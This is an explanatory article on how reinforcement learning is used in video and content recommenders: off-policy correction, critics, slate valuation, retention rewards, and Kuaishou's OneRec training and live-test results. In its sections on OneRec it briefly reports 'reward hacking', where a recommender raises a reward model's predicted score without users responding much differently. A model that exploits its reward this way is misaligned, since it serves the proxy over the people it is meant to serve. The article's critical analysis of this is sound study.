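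When all rewards are zero or more, the error is reversed, and items that were never shown look worthless. Subtracting the same amount from every reward shouldn't change which policy is best, but here it can change which one training selects. A platform that adds large penalties for user reports could therefore change how its system treats videos it has never shown.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle items that were never shown. Engineers can ban these items, but this excludes good ones and requires the system to check its old policies at every request. They can predict the missing rewards, but the predictions may be wrong. Or they can limit how much probability a new policy gives to these items, which worked particularly well in the researchers' experiments. None of these methods provides data on how users react to the items, which a platform can get only through exploration.

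A changing catalogue makes this harder. Suppose engineers estimate the old policy from a week of logs, and a video went online on the last day. Its share of the week's recommendations is about a seventh of its current share, so its weight comes out about seven times too high. YouTube trained on data less than 24 hours old, which limits this error. Chen and colleagues argue that methods that keep each new policy close to the last one don't suit recommendation, because new videos and changing tastes call for large changes. However, their own approximation is least accurate when the policy changes a lot.

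### Correcting more of the session

In July 2026, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian internet company VK restored some of the ratios that YouTube had dropped. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, they trained a two-tower model on Yambda-5B, a public data set of five billion interactions with music tracks. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. Each track's reward is 1 if the user liked it, plus a tenth of the fraction played, and the discount factor is 0.9. Tracks that users searched for count as part of their history, not as choices by the policy.

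The researchers first trained a transformer to predict what the old system would recommend, then froze it. The new policy started as a copy of this model. The importance weight for each track is that track's ratio multiplied by the ratios for up to nine later tracks, with a cap on the product. In the documentary example, the first part would lose most of its credit for the second if the new policy was unlikely to recommend the second part.

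Matveev and colleagues compared this policy with two supervised models, one trained to predict the next recommended track and another trained only on tracks that users had liked or played in full. All three had the same architecture and training budget. The researchers tested them on the last week of the logs and estimated the reward per session with importance weights, with a model of user reactions, and with a "doubly robust" combination of the two.

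| Model | Importance weights | User model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-track prediction | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| Prediction of liked or completed tracks | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1.290 | 0.532 | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE with one ratio | 1.411 | 0.539 | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE with up to ten ratios | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

The ranking of the methods is encouraging. REINFORCE without the correction did worse than the simpler model trained on liked and completed tracks, and using ten ratios was slightly better than using one. The combined estimate fell slightly with fifteen.

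The size of the benefit is much less clear. Ten-ratio REINFORCE beats the better supervised model by 10 percent on the first estimate, 0.2 percent on the second, and 2 percent on the third. Real sessions logged under the old system earned 0.586 on average. Every new policy scores below that average with the user model and above it with the combined estimate. The importance-weighted figures are more than twice the average, which Matveev and colleagues attribute to capped weights and an imperfect model of the old policy.

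The best cap was 0.5. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every weight equals 1 and is capped at 0.5. After that, a recommendation counts for less if the new policy has become less than half as likely to make it and the ones that followed. Recommendations never get extra weight for being rare in the logs, though giving them that weight was the main purpose of the correction at YouTube. The paper claims to avoid YouTube's bias about which states users reach, but the method still drops the ratios for earlier steps, which would correct that bias.

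Matveev and colleagues also tried simulating several possible eight-track continuations and recommending the first track of the best one. This raised the predicted reward for every model, and the model trained on liked and completed tracks slightly overtook REINFORCE. But they used the same user model to choose the continuations and score the results, so part of the gain could come from exploiting that model's errors. No listener received any of these recommendations, and the researchers plan to compare their estimates with live tests on a short-video platform.

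### One reward, many policies

The next table shows how much the outcome of the ten-item simulation depends on factors other than the reward. In every row, item $i$ earns a reward of $i$ and training has unlimited data. The old system favours the worst items, as before, except in the second row. The figures follow from the update formula.

| Training set-up | Most likely item | Chance of item 10 | Average reward |
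|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 and 6 | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| No correction, but the old system showed all items equally | 10 | 18.2% | 7.0 |
| Weights capped at 0.5 | 5 and 6 | 4.8% | 5.7 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 7 | 13.0% | 8.2 |
| Weights capped at 20 | 9 | 40.4% | 9.4 |
| No cap | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| No cap, with item 10's logging probability estimated at 2.1% instead of 1.8% | 9 | 0% | 9 |

In the last row, an error of 0.3 percentage points in the estimate of the old policy removes the best item completely. The estimate is too high, which makes item 10's weight too small, so its reward of 10 counts as about 8.7, less than item 9's reward.

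A real recommender has millions of items, limited data and a separate set of probabilities for every user state, so nobody can work out its result in a table like this. Someone who knew YouTube's exact reward would still need the logs, the cap and the second head's estimates to predict which videos the policy would favour. When another team changes any recommender that contributes to the logs, this one's training data changes too.

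Live experiments also don't fully show how a new model will behave after launch. YouTube tested each new model on a small share of users, so almost all of its training data still came from the control model. Once the new model launched to everyone, its own recommendations began to fill the logs it learned from, and the next version started from data that no experiment had covered.

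## Learning to value long-term engagement

A short-video app has two clips that it could show someone next. Clip A earns a reward of 1, after which the person closes the app. Clip B earns only 0.6, but the person stays for four more clips that earn 0.6 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, clip B is worth

$$0.6\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) \approx 2.46$$

Counting rewards over many steps instead of one changes the learner's choice from A to B. YouTube's REINFORCE system estimated each video's total reward by adding up the rewards that followed it in the logs. Those sums are noisy and depend on what the old system recommended next. The main alternative is to train a network to predict the total.

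### The critic

This network is called a critic. Its output $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted total of discounted rewards if the system shows item $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a particular policy. The value of one step should equal its own reward plus the discounted value of the next step, a relation known as the Bellman equation. Training pushes the critic towards satisfying it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

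Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and recommendation, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. The target in square brackets includes the critic's estimate for the next step, so training doesn't have to wait for the session to end.

The table shows how this works for the two clips. All estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 1, and each pass through the log uses the estimates from the previous pass.

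| Pass | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.46 |

The value of the later clips moves back by one step per pass, and B overtakes A on the second.

The formula above is the SARSA update, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It uses the next recommendation in the log, so the critic learns the value of the policy that produced the log. Q-learning instead uses the next recommendation with the highest estimated value, so it directly approximates the value of the best possible policy. Lin and colleagues note that value-based methods have much less variance than methods that adjust the policy directly, but converge slowly.

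### Valuing a whole page

On a page of thumbnails, the action is the entire slate. Ten ordered places and 1,000 candidates allow about $10^{30}$ slates. The logs can cover almost none of them, and a server has only tens of milliseconds to find a good one.

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *SLATEQ*, reduced this to the problem of valuing single items. They assume that the user picks at most one item from a slate, and that the reward and the user's next state depend only on that item. Coming back to the page for a second video counts as a new slate. The value of a slate $A$ is then an average over what the user might pick:

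$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i), \qquad P(i \mid s,A) = \frac{v_i}{v_{\varnothing} + \sum_{j \in A} v_j}$$

The critic learns $\bar Q(s,i)$, the long-term value of item $i$ once the user has clicked on it. The item's immediate appeal is $v_i$, which can come from the platform's existing click predictor, and $v_{\varnothing}$ is the appeal of picking nothing.

An example from the paper shows how items compete. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. One item has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, and two others each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Sorting by appeal times value selects the first item and one of the others, a two-item slate worth $(1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65$. A slate of the two less appealing items is worth 0.67, because the first item would draw clicks away from a more valuable one. Ie and colleagues show how to find the best slate exactly in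 a reasonable time, but YouTube's test used plain sorting, which is faster.

SlateQ's assumption about rewards leaves out everything the user sees but doesn't click. If a page of lurid thumbnails makes someone use the app less, SlateQ can't attribute the drop in engagement to the thumbnails they didn't click.

The researchers first tested SlateQ on simulated users with a limited time budget, which satisfying items used up more slowly. A one-step learner earned 4.5 percent more reward than random slates, the version of SlateQ later tested on YouTube earned 5.8 percent more, and the best version earned 9.7 percent more. In a similar simulation, a learner that looked many steps ahead had too many values to learn, one for each of 1,140 possible slates. It earned only 2.2 percent more than random slates, about half the one-step learner's gain.

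The simulation was also designed to favour long horizons. Topics differed in quality, and consuming an item usually increased a user's interest in its topic, so a policy could earn more reward later by steering users' tastes.

The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, give the details. The existing ranker combined several predictions, and the engineers replaced only its forecast of immediate engagement with the critic's long-term value. The network's structure and inputs stayed the same. Training used SARSA on pairs of consecutive visits to the homepage, and since these could be minutes or days apart, the discount depended on time:

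$$\gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$$

For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c$ is one day, a reward three days later counts for 73 percent of its value.

Engagement rose significantly and stayed above that of the control group. The paper gives no overall figure, but the scale on its chart of daily gains ends at 1.2 percent. Because so little else changed, this test comes closer to isolating the value of looking ahead than the REINFORCE experiments did. But it measured engagement, so it can't show whether people were more satisfied.

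### Adding a critic to a policy

SlateQ has no separate policy network, because it simply sorts items by value. An actor-critic system has both. The actor is the policy, and the critic's estimates replace the logged sum of rewards in the policy's update. In the one-step form that Lin and colleagues describe, the direction of the update depends on

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for a state, averaged over the policy's choices. If the critic expected 2 more minutes of watching, and the person watches a clip for 1 minute and reaches a state worth 3, then $\delta = 1 + 2.7 - 2 = 1.7$. The clip did better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to show it in that state.

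With REINFORCE at YouTube, a video still received credit for whatever the old system showed next. A critic can also help with this problem, because its target can use the new policy's next choice instead of the logged one. Minmin Chen and Ed Chi, who helped build YouTube's REINFORCE system, took up this approach with four colleagues in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2022).

In multi-task fusion, the actor replaces hand-set weights by choosing how to combine the predicted user actions into a score, so it doesn't have to choose among millions of videos. *EnhancedRL* (2024) describes a deployed actor-critic system of this kind and reports a 3.84 percent increase in "valid consumption" and a 0.58 percent increase in time spent.

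Kuaishou tested an actor-critic system in which a session runs from opening the app to leaving it. Compared with an older method that searched for good settings by trial and error, it increased time in the app by 0.15 percent and watch time by 0.33 percent. But the number of videos viewed fell by 0.49 percent and follows fell by 1.08 percent. Kuaishou launched the system to everyone anyway. Its engineers have also worked on constrained objectives, which maximise one total while keeping others above a floor:

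$$\max_{\pi} J_{\text{watch}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \ge c_k$$

Setting a minimum number of follows would rule out a policy that increased watch time but lost too many follows, though someone would still have to choose that minimum.

### When the estimates diverge

A critic's estimates can grow without limit when its network shares parameters between situations, its training targets contain its own estimates, and its data comes from another policy. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and Rawat treats it as the central challenge in the theory of reinforcement learning.

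The problem appears even in a critic with a single parameter $w$, which values a casual viewer at $w$ and a keen viewer at $2w$. In this example no recommendation earns a reward, so both values should be zero. The log contains only steps in which a casual viewer becomes keen. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the casual viewer is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, which is further from zero than the current estimate, $w$. Each update therefore increases both $w$ and the target. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ grows by 8 percent per update and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100 updates.

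Taking away any one of the three ingredients would stop the growth:

- With a separate parameter for each kind of viewer, raising the casual viewer's value would leave the keen viewer's value alone.
- With targets made only of real rewards, every target would be zero.
- With logs from the policy that the critic is valuing, the data would also contain keen viewers leaving without having earned anything, and these steps would pull $w$ down faster than the others push it up.

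If value estimates diverged in a live ranker, it would promote items for reasons unrelated to how users reacted to them. Engineers would probably notice values in the thousands, but Rawat warns that training can also settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign.

To stabilize training, the YouTube team computed its targets with a "label network", a copy of the critic refreshed only at intervals. The targets stay fixed between refreshes, but new information takes longer to reach them. A label network wouldn't stop the growth in the one-parameter example, where each copy could be up to 80 percent larger than the last. Training with SARSA on recent logs from the system's own policy addresses the cause more directly, but each round only improves on the policy that produced the logs, so reaching a much better one can take many rounds. Lin and colleagues still call the stability of actor-critic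 methods unsatisfactory, because the policy and the estimates used to train it keep changing together.

### Items the logs barely cover

Critics trained only on logs also tend to give unrealistic values to recommendations that the logs don't contain, as *Towards Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Policies* (2024) explains. Choosing the highest estimate makes this worse. If 1,000 obscure clips are all worth 1, and their estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate will be about 2.6. A system that ranks by these estimates will show that clip ahead of clip B, which really is worth 2.46. In Q-learning, the inflated estimate also enters the target for the previous step, which spreads the error.

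Showing the clip to people would correct the estimate, but a system that learns from a fixed log never gets that correction. Once its policy goes live, the feed can fill with obscure items because there is so little data on them.

Some remedies make the critic more pessimistic. *An Efficient Continuous Control Perspective for Reinforcement-Learning-based Sequential Recommendation* (2024) trains it to give lower values to the new policy's choices and higher values to choices in the log. Other methods restrict the policy. *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) limits how far the new policy's probabilities can move from those of the old system. *ResAct*, a method for optimising long-term engagement, first reconstructs what the live system would do and then learns an adjustment, which keeps the new policy close to choices that are well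 covered by the logs.

Xue and colleagues ran into the problem when training their PrefRec system. The ordinary critic update didn't perform well, and they suspected that the policy's choices may have differed too much from the logged ones. They added a second value network and trained it with expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If two logged choices are equally common and have values of 1 and 3, ordinary regression gives an estimate of 2. With nine times the penalty on underestimates, the estimate is 2.8. The network thus approximates the value of the better logged choices without needing estimates for choices outside the log.

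These remedies keep the new system close to the old one, so an excellent clip that the old system rarely showed still depends on exploration to be shown.

### Rewarding a return visit

Platforms also want people to come back, and they can reward the policy when a user returns, though it is hard to trace a return visit to any one video. Xue and colleagues point out that if a platform gives rewards only at the start or end of a session, almost every step has a reward of zero, so the policy has little to learn from.

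It is hard to tell which clips brought a person back to an app. If someone watches 200 clips and returns the next day, a discount factor of 0.95 per clip gives the first clip 0.004 percent as much credit as the last, even though the last may be the one that made the person stop watching. Without discounting, all 200 clips get the same credit. Only comparisons across many users can separate the clips' effects, which are small. If one clip raised the chance of a return from 50.0 to 50.1 percent, a standard experiment would need about 4 million people in each group to detect it reliably. A network can pool data from similar clips, but it can also credit the wrong cause. People who already love an app return often, so the clips they tend to see will seem to bring people back unless the user state captures their loyalty.

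Kuaishou approached this by looking at relationships between viewers and creators over time. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to increase the lifelong value of each viewer-creator pair. Many pairs have interacted once or never, so the system needs an extra component to learn about them. The engineers first used the system to raise revenue from live streams. In November and December 2024 they tested it on the short-video feed with 20 percent of users. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent, daily time in the app by 0.083 percent, and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. The paper claims that even a 0.02 percent gain in retention reflects "millions of additional active users", which can't be right, since 0.02 percent of a billion people is 200,000.

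Pinterest, an image-sharing platform where people save posts called Pins, has instead used earlier signals. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether people will return to the Pins they save. Pinterest tested it for two months in 2025 with around 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent, and the effect was larger over seven days than on the same day.

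*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026) followed with a more general version. Pinterest's engineers looked for actions early in a session that predict later retention, and turned them into rewards that work with any kind of model. They report gains in engagement and retention, and the method now runs in the home feed, related Pins, search and notifications. They considered reinforcement learning, but objected that it usually needs rewards designed for each task, a lot of computation, and a separate implementation for each part of the app. The weakness of their approach is that an action can predict that a user will return without causing it. For example, keen users may save more Pins, but getting other users to save more won't necessarily make them keener to return.

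### Does looking ahead beat a good proxy?

Three live tests compared a many-step system with a one-step alternative.

| Test | One-step alternative | Result of looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SlateQ on YouTube | Same network, trained on immediate engagement | Higher engagement, on a chart that ends at 1.2% |
| Kuaishou, discount factor of 0.95 | Discount factor of zero | Time in app +0.089%, videos viewed +0.37%, follows unchanged |
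| RecoMind | Greedy one-step policy | Videos watched +8.85%, watches of at least ten seconds +15.81% |

*RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video streaming platform, with gains many times larger than those in the other studies. One possible reason is that its baseline was a greedy policy, which may leave more room for improvement than the highly tuned production model YouTube compared its critic with. A ten-second watch is also an easy threshold to meet. The method optimises value within a session, so the result doesn't show whether people come back the next day.

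The Kuaishou comparison is useful because it tested the effect of the discount factor. It suggests that valuing future rewards increases time spent in the app, but by less than 0.1%. On a platform that size, the gain may still be worthwhile if the critic is stable enough to maintain.

OneRec can't settle this question because it optimises a one-step objective, and Matveev and colleagues note that OxygenREC, a similar system, doesn't optimise long-term reward either. The one-step systems in the table optimised immediate engagement or picked greedily, so they are weaker baselines than a ranker trained on a proxy that engineers selected because it predicts retention. A direct test would give one group of users a many-step policy and another a ranker trained on signals like Pinterest's, then compare how many in each group were still using the app months later.

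## Reinforcement learning on models that generate recommendations

Kuaishou trains its OneRec system without a critic. The model generates hundreds of video recommendations for one user, the reward model predicts the user's response to each, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the videos with the best scores. Most public information about the method comes from Kuaishou's own reports, and the company ran all the live tests in them.

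### Why copying the old feed isn't enough

In pre-training, the first stage, OneRec learns to predict the semantic ID of the next video in the logs. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each video appears there. Suppose the old recommender showed a certain kind of user a football clip 80 times and a pottery clip 20 times. The prediction with the lowest loss is then 80 percent football and 20 percent pottery, even if these users would have preferred pottery. *OneLoc* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this same limitation as the reason for adding reinforcement learning to Kuaishou's recommender for local shops and restaurants.

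Filtering the log helps a little. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of the system, from February 2025, which generated lists of five videos. They trained it on good sessions, chosen by criteria such as whether the person had watched at least five videos. This filtering removes videos that people disliked, but it can't add videos that the old system never showed.

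Deng and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training on 1 percent of the data. The model generated 128 lists for a user, a reward model scored them, and the engineers kept only the best list $w$ and the worst list $l$. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method from language models, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(l)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(l)}\right)$$

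Here $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the better list gains probability relative to the worse one, which can happen even if both lists become less likely, as long as the worse one drops faster.

In a live test on 1 percent of traffic, the new system increased total watch time over the old one by 1.21 percent without the preference pairs and by 1.68 percent with them. Using pairs for 5 percent of the data took five times the computing power and improved the results only slightly. Deng and colleagues concede that the system was still weak on likes. Their offline tests couldn't have shown why, because the reward model that scored the results had also picked the pairs.

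### The post-training loop

The *OneRec Technical Report*, from June 2025, replaces the pairs with whole groups of videos. After pre-training, the model keeps learning to predict the next video from live data. Reinforcement learning runs alongside in a loop:

1. The training system picks 1 percent of the users in the live data at random.
2. A separate service, running a recent copy of the model, generates 512 videos for each of them.
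3. The reward model gives every video a P-Score, Kuaishou's learned engagement score.
4. The training system compares the scores and adjusts the model's probabilities.
5. Every 1,000 training steps, it sends the new parameters to the service that generates the videos.

Kuaishou has about 400 million daily users, so generating one group for 1 percent of them means scoring about two billion videos. When the engineers raised the group size from 128 to 512, users went from spending 1.49 percent more time in the app than under the old system to spending 1.82 percent more. Groups of 2,048 brought no further gain.

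The reward covers only the user's predicted reaction to a single video, so this is still one-step optimisation. The February version scored five videos together but nothing after them.

### Comparing a video with its group

OneRec's training is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers developed for language models. For a group of $G$ videos with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of video $i$ is

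$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the video more likely for that user, and a negative one makes it less likely. The group's average replaces the critic's estimate of what the system could expect in that state, as *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains.

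If a group of four videos has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same advantages. So even if the user would probably skip the best video in a poor group, it gets as much reinforcement as the best video in a good group.

When every reward in a group is the same, the model learns nothing from that group. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) identifies this as a common problem with semantic IDs. If the first token leads to the wrong broad category, all the generated items can miss the target and get the same reward.

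### Early clipping

The service that generates the videos can be up to 1,000 steps behind the model in training, so a video's probability may have changed by the time its score arrives. GRPO accounts for this with the ratio $\rho_i$ of the current probability to the probability at generation, which is an importance weight. It maximises the group's average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

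where clip keeps the ratio within the stated range. If the advantage is positive, the update stops once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, because the clipped term is then the smaller one and no longer changes. If the advantage is negative, the minimum selects the unclipped term instead, and the update keeps growing with the ratio.

Suppose a video's probability was 0.001 percent when the service generated it and is 0.05 percent now. The ratio is 50, so a negative score produces an update 50 times as strong as it would at a ratio of 1. A few such videos can outweigh the rest of the training data and wreck the model, a failure known as gradient explosion. Kuaishou's remedy, early clipping, changes the old probability in the ratio's denominator:

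$$\pi'_{\text{old}} = \max\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{1+\epsilon+\delta},\ \pi_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Training treats $\pi_{\text{now}}$ in this formula as a constant. The formula keeps the ratio from exceeding $1+\epsilon+\delta$. Kuaishou set $\delta$ to 0.1, so with an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the ratio in the example drops from 50 to 1.3. The model still learns that the video was a bad choice, but this one example can't overwhelm everything else it learns.

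### The squeezing effect

Even with clipping, reinforcement learning also had the side effect of making the model generate many invalid semantic IDs, which match no video. Fewer than one possible ID in 500 belongs to a video, but the pre-trained model had learned to generate mostly valid ones. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the IDs it generated were invalid.

Kuaishou's engineers attribute this to the squeezing effect, which earlier research had described in language models. In a softmax, penalising one option lowers its score and raises the score of each other option in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the others gains the most. The table shows one large update with invented numbers, treating all invalid IDs as a single option.

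| Option | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite video | 60% | +1.2 | 87.0% |
| Video with a negative advantage | 20% | −1.6 | 1.8% |
| Another valid video | 15% | +0.3 | 8.8% |
| IDs that match no video | 5% | +0.1 | 2.4% |

The penalised video is now less likely than the invalid IDs. The other valid video has lost about 40 percent of its probability, although the update did not target it. This matters mainly because OneRec generates 512 candidates per request, so it has to go far down the list, where valid and invalid IDs have become hard to tell apart.

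The engineers responded with a format reward. From 128 generated IDs they selected five, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1, and ignored the invalid ones, since penalising them would have caused more squeezing. When they selected the five most probable IDs, those soon became 100 percent valid, but the share of valid IDs among all 128 rose and then fell, so the model had become reliable only in the part of its output that the reward covered. Selecting five at random instead raised the overall share steadily to 95 percent. In live use, the format reward increased time in the app by 0.13 percent and watch time by 0.30 percent.

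### Changing the feed through the reward

In many of their tests, Kuaishou's engineers used a simpler reward than the P-Score. This reward was the predicted probability that the user would view the video. In one of these tests, with 128 candidates per request, reinforcement learning raised the gain in app time over the old system from 1.11 to 1.49 percent. But the number of videos viewed fell from 12.75 to 15.06 percent below the old system's. Compared with a version without the P-Score, using it as the reward increased app time by 0.26 percent on Kuaishou and 0.22 percent on Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app. The number of videos viewed also rose, by 0.17 and 0.35 percent respectively.

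Another test compared videos generated by the current model with videos generated by the fixed pre-trained one. Using the current model raised the predicted reward by 5.6 percent, but the gain in app time rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 percent. The *OneRec Technical Report* calls this "slight reward hacking" and attributes it to a poorly defined reward. It doesn't meet the stricter definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the true reward to fall below its earlier level. But it does show that a model can raise its predicted reward without users responding much differently.

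Many of Kuaishou's creators are "viral content farms", which mostly repost and recut other people's videos. Without filters, OneRec showed considerably more of these videos than the old system did. The engineers also used the reward to correct this. They set a target share for farm videos, and whenever the actual share exceeded it, they multiplied the P-Score of those videos by a factor between 0 and 1. Exposure to farm videos fell by 9.59 percent, while watch time and app time stayed stable.

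This worked, but the report overstates how new it is when it calls such control through the reward "fundamentally unavailable in traditional recommendation systems". A conventional ranker can also multiply the scores of certain items, as X does with posts from accounts a person doesn't follow. Kuaishou's version builds the adjustment into the model's probabilities, but it has a limit that adjusting them directly wouldn't have. If all 512 videos in a group come from content farms, multiplying every reward by 0.5 halves both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation. The advantages therefore stay the same, and the model learns to recommend the best farm video as strongly as it would have without the penalty.

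### Live results

In its main test, Kuaishou ran OneRec on 5 percent of traffic for a week. One group received the generative model's output directly. For another, the reward model also scored the generated candidates at the time of the request and selected the best. The table shows the changes relative to the old pipeline.

| | Kuaishou, model alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, model alone | Lite, with selection |
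|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |
| Seven-day lifetime (a retention measure) | – | +0.05% | – | +0.08% |

The model tested alone had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Time in the app differed from the old pipeline's by less than 0.1 percent, which Kuaishou considers insignificant, but the model got fewer likes, follows and comments. The headline gains appeared only when the reward model also selected the videos. Still, a single network kept users in the app about as long as a pipeline that many teams had tuned for years, which is an achievement and makes its lower running costs more attractive.

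Reinforcement learning partly overlaps with selection, because a system that selects from more candidates has a better chance of finding a good video without this training. In the earlier tests with the simpler reward, reinforcement learning improved time in the app by 0.49 percentage points with 32 candidates per request, 0.38 with 128, and 0.09 with 512. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that GRPO can improve the top of the list while making the model worse at supplying the hundreds of candidates that a later ranker needs. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) instead applies the reward while the model is generating IDs, without retraining it. On data from Kuaishou's live streams, this also shifted the candidates towards the chosen business goals.

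Some of OneRec's advantage over the old pipeline also came from giving people fresh recommendations. At busy times, Kuaishou saved computing power by showing leftover results from a user's earlier requests, and OneRec replaced only this cached traffic, about a quarter of the total. To check this, Kuaishou ran another group in which the old pipeline computed new results for every request. Compared with that group, OneRec increased time in the app by 0.20 percent on Kuaishou and 0.55 percent on Lite, less than half of the headline gains. Seven-day lifetime rose by 0.03 and 0.02 percent, and likes on Lite fell by 1.71 percent.

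### Rewards from real viewing

Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) named two limits of this approach. One was inefficient sampling. The system had to generate and score hundreds of videos for every training group, so Kuaishou could use the approach for only 1 percent of users. The other was potential reward hacking, in which the recommender exploits the reward model's errors. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OneBar*, raise the same objection for Kuaishou's search suggestions and do without a separate reward model. They add that such a model inherits the biases of the logs it is trained on.

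By then OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so it had plenty of real user reactions to its own recommendations. The second version uses these reactions as rewards. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's history of videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute clip, and watched 80 percent of clips of similar length for 40 seconds or less, the score is 0.8. The top quarter of viewings in each batch get an advantage of +1, those the user marked with "dislike" get −1, and all others get 0.

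Early clipping didn't limit some of the large gradients that real negative feedback produced. Kuaishou couldn't calculate the original probability of videos that the old pipeline had picked, so its engineers set the ratio of new to original probability to 1. Clipping leaves a ratio of 1 unchanged, but the gradient with respect to a video's probability $p$ is still proportional to $1/p$. For a disliked video with a probability of 0.1 percent, this factor is 1,000, although there is hardly any probability left to remove. For disliked videos, the new method replaces the original probability with a value of at least $1-p$, which reduces the factor from 1,000 to about 1.

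Setting the ratio to 1 also makes the update for a well-watched video from the old pipeline identical to ordinary supervised training on that video. The update omits YouTube's correction for how often the old system showed each video. Only videos that OneRec itself recommended have a known probability, and their weight can't exceed 1.

The data source made a large difference in live tests. When the engineers used only viewings from the old pipeline, comments on Kuaishou fell by 4.98 percent compared with the first version of OneRec. When they included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.39 percent. They then compared real feedback with the reward model, using the new architecture for both. The table shows the changes on the main app relative to the first version.

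| | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |

Rewarding the model with real user feedback increased time in the app by only 0.03 percentage points more than using the P-Score did, well below Kuaishou's threshold for significance. The main difference is in comments, because the P-Score counts them and the feedback reward doesn't. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* claims that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking. These rewards remove a reward model's prediction errors, but watch time can still be a poor proxy for what users value.

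Kuaishou used only real feedback in the deployed version to keep the system simple. Compared with the first version, a larger model trained this way increased time in the app by 0.467 percent on Kuaishou and 0.741 percent on Lite, and seven-day lifetime by 0.069 and 0.034 percent respectively. The reward is still one-step, and the engineers acknowledge that they link short-term and long-term value with a rule instead of optimising long-term value directly.

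In a separate test, OneRec-V2 handled all the traffic for 1 percent of users. Comments rose by 29.2 percent on Kuaishou, but views of new videos fell by 44.7 percent there and by 36.7 percent on Lite. The company calls the drop a critical challenge and doesn't identify the cause. It may be that new videos can't receive a reward based on real viewing until the system shows them, or that the old pipeline had special support for new videos, which this test bypassed.

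### Results at other companies

JD.com, a Chinese shopping site, found a milder form of the invalid-ID problem. According to *GenRec* (2026), 4.96 percent of its model's output was invalid before reinforcement learning and 6.03 percent after ordinary GRPO. A version that added supervised training and a mixed reward reduced this to 2.68 percent. When the engineers removed a gating rule from the reward, ordinary GRPO produced only 1.75 percent invalid output, but it less often found the items users wanted.

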